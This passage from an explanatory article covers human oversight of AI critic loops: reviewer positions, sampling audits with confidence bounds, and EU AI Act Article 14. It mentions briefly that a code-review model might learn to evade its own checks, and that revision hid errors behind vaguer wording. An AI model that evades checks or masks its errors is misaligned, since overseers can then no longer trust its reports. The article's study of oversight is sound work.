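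That is more convincing for an internal test product with a few hundred users than for a payment system, where a mistake may be costly before anyone can correct it. At one stage the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up poor-quality code, until they wrote rules that let agents do most of the cleanup. Lopopolo gives no defect rate and says the team does not yet know whether the code's structure will stay coherent over several years.

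OpenAI's code-review team, Trębacz and colleagues, agrees that there is too much code for people to oversee thoroughly, but is more cautious. It warns that teams could start treating a review that finds no problems as a guarantee of safety, when it is only one layer of defence. The team also watches for signs that the model is learning to evade its own checks, but acknowledges that it has no clean, direct way to measure this.

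Cihan, İçöz and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review*, propose a compromise in which a model comments on code and its author revises it until the model has no more suggestions. A named person then decides whether someone else should review the result. This saves time and makes one person accountable, but that person needs evidence besides the model's clean report to decide well. The models tested, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now old, and the better one correctly judged only 68.5 per cent of a mixed set of programs.

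Newer models are much better at reviewing code, but not good enough to review every change alone. Between February and July 2026, the best result on Yang and colleagues' public benchmark rose from 47.7 to 71.9 per cent. Performance was up to 25.5 per cent lower on the company code. Some failures came from relying on the author's account of the code. In one case, every model accepted a faulty condition because the description and a code comment both stated what it was meant to do. Yang and colleagues conclude that automated review without people is currently suitable only for narrow changes with minor consequences. For more serious changes, they recommend that an accountable person make the final decision.

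The volume of output is a good reason not to have people read everything. It doesn't support having them approve every fix instead, since that also takes time and directs them to errors the critic has already found. They may do better to review a few consequential outputs, the critic's criteria, or samples of the output.

### What each position can catch

The earlier batch of 100 lamp summaries can be used to compare the four positions. After the loop, 10 of them still contained a false claim. The critic had missed 6 of these claims, and revision had hidden the other 4 with vaguer wording.

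A person who approved each fix would have seen the 14 errors the critic reported, including the 4 bad rewordings. They could have caught those 4 by comparing each new sentence with the specification sheet, but would have had no reason to look at the 6 summaries with missed errors. A final reviewer who read all 100 summaries and found half the remaining errors would catch 5. An auditor who checked 20 at random would expect to find 2, and would have about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one. Any of these people could report the errors they found to whoever writes the criteria, who could then help prevent errors in every later batch by requiring a figure for every claim about battery life.

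| Position | Errors it can catch | Errors it tends to miss | Power over the current output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the criteria | Whole types of error, before the first draft | Errors nobody anticipated, and breaches the critic overlooks | Only through the critic |
| Approving each fix | False alarms and bad repairs | Anything the critic did not report | Can refuse a repair |
| Reviewing the final output | Missed errors, hidden errors and damage from revision | Rare errors, and those that need an unavailable source | Can stop the output |
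| Auditing samples | Patterns of error and the critic's blind spots | Most individual errors outside the sample | None, unless release waits for the audit |

The positions work best together because the auditor discovers what the critic misses, but only someone who can change the criteria or the critic can act on those findings. If an error could cause serious harm before an audit finds it, someone also needs to review the output before release.

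### Auditing a sample

An audit can put a number on how much a clean report is worth. Suppose an auditor picks 300 outputs at random from those the critic has passed, checks each one against an independent source and finds no defects. If the true defect rate is q, the chance of this happening is

(1 − q)³⁰⁰

Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest defect rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence:

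q = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

or just under 1 per cent. A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of outputs checked, which *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a 2007 guide for medical researchers, calls the rule of three. Finding even one defect among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

Whether 1 per cent is low enough depends on the consequences. A shop with 10,000 lamp summaries could still have errors in up to 100 of them. In Lijo's example, checking stops being worthwhile only when the error rate is below 0.85 per cent, so 352 clean audits would be needed to justify leaving the outputs unchecked.

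The calculation assumes that the auditor misses nothing. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* makes the same point about drug trials, where a report of no side effects means little unless readers know how thoroughly researchers looked for them. An auditor who misses half the defects can claim only that the defect rate is below about 2 per cent. The auditor is also looking for something rare, since a sample of 300 contains only about three defects if 1 per cent of outputs are defective.

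An organisation can measure the auditor's recall by secretly planting known defects in the sample. If the auditor finds 24 of 30, their recall is about 80 per cent, and the limit rises from 0.99 per cent to about 1.2 per cent (0.99/0.80). The planted defects also make errors more common, which may help the auditor stay alert. But they need to resemble the errors a critic misses, because obvious ones would make the auditor's recall look too high.

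The audit's result applies only to the kind of output in the sample. A new model, a different critic or harder tasks would require a new audit. If outputs that passed only after revision are more likely to be defective, as they were in the lamp example, the auditor should sample them separately. Otherwise a low overall defect rate could hide a high rate among the revised outputs.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

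The European Union's AI Act sets legal requirements for human oversight in Article 14. They apply to high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and not to a loop that writes lamp summaries. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable its overseers to

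- understand its capabilities and limits and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance,
- remain aware of automation bias,
- interpret its output correctly,
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output, and
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

A separate provision, Article 26, requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

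Suppose a hiring tool ranks applicants, a critic checks the ranking against a list of rules, and a recruiter approves each correction. The approval step gives the recruiter some power to override the tool, but it doesn't help them notice if the tool is rejecting good applicants for a reason the rules don't cover. To meet the monitoring requirement, the recruiter would probably also need access to the applications and time to read some of the rejected ones. These duties do not apply yet, so it is still unclear how regulators will treat such arrangements.

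The requirement to be aware of automation bias is modest, since people can be aware of a bias and still have it. General warnings seem to do little, and the flight simulations suggest that telling people about the bias and also encouraging them to verify helps more.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July and postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

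Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Except in some police, border, migration and asylum uses, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But each of them still starts from the match that the system suggested.
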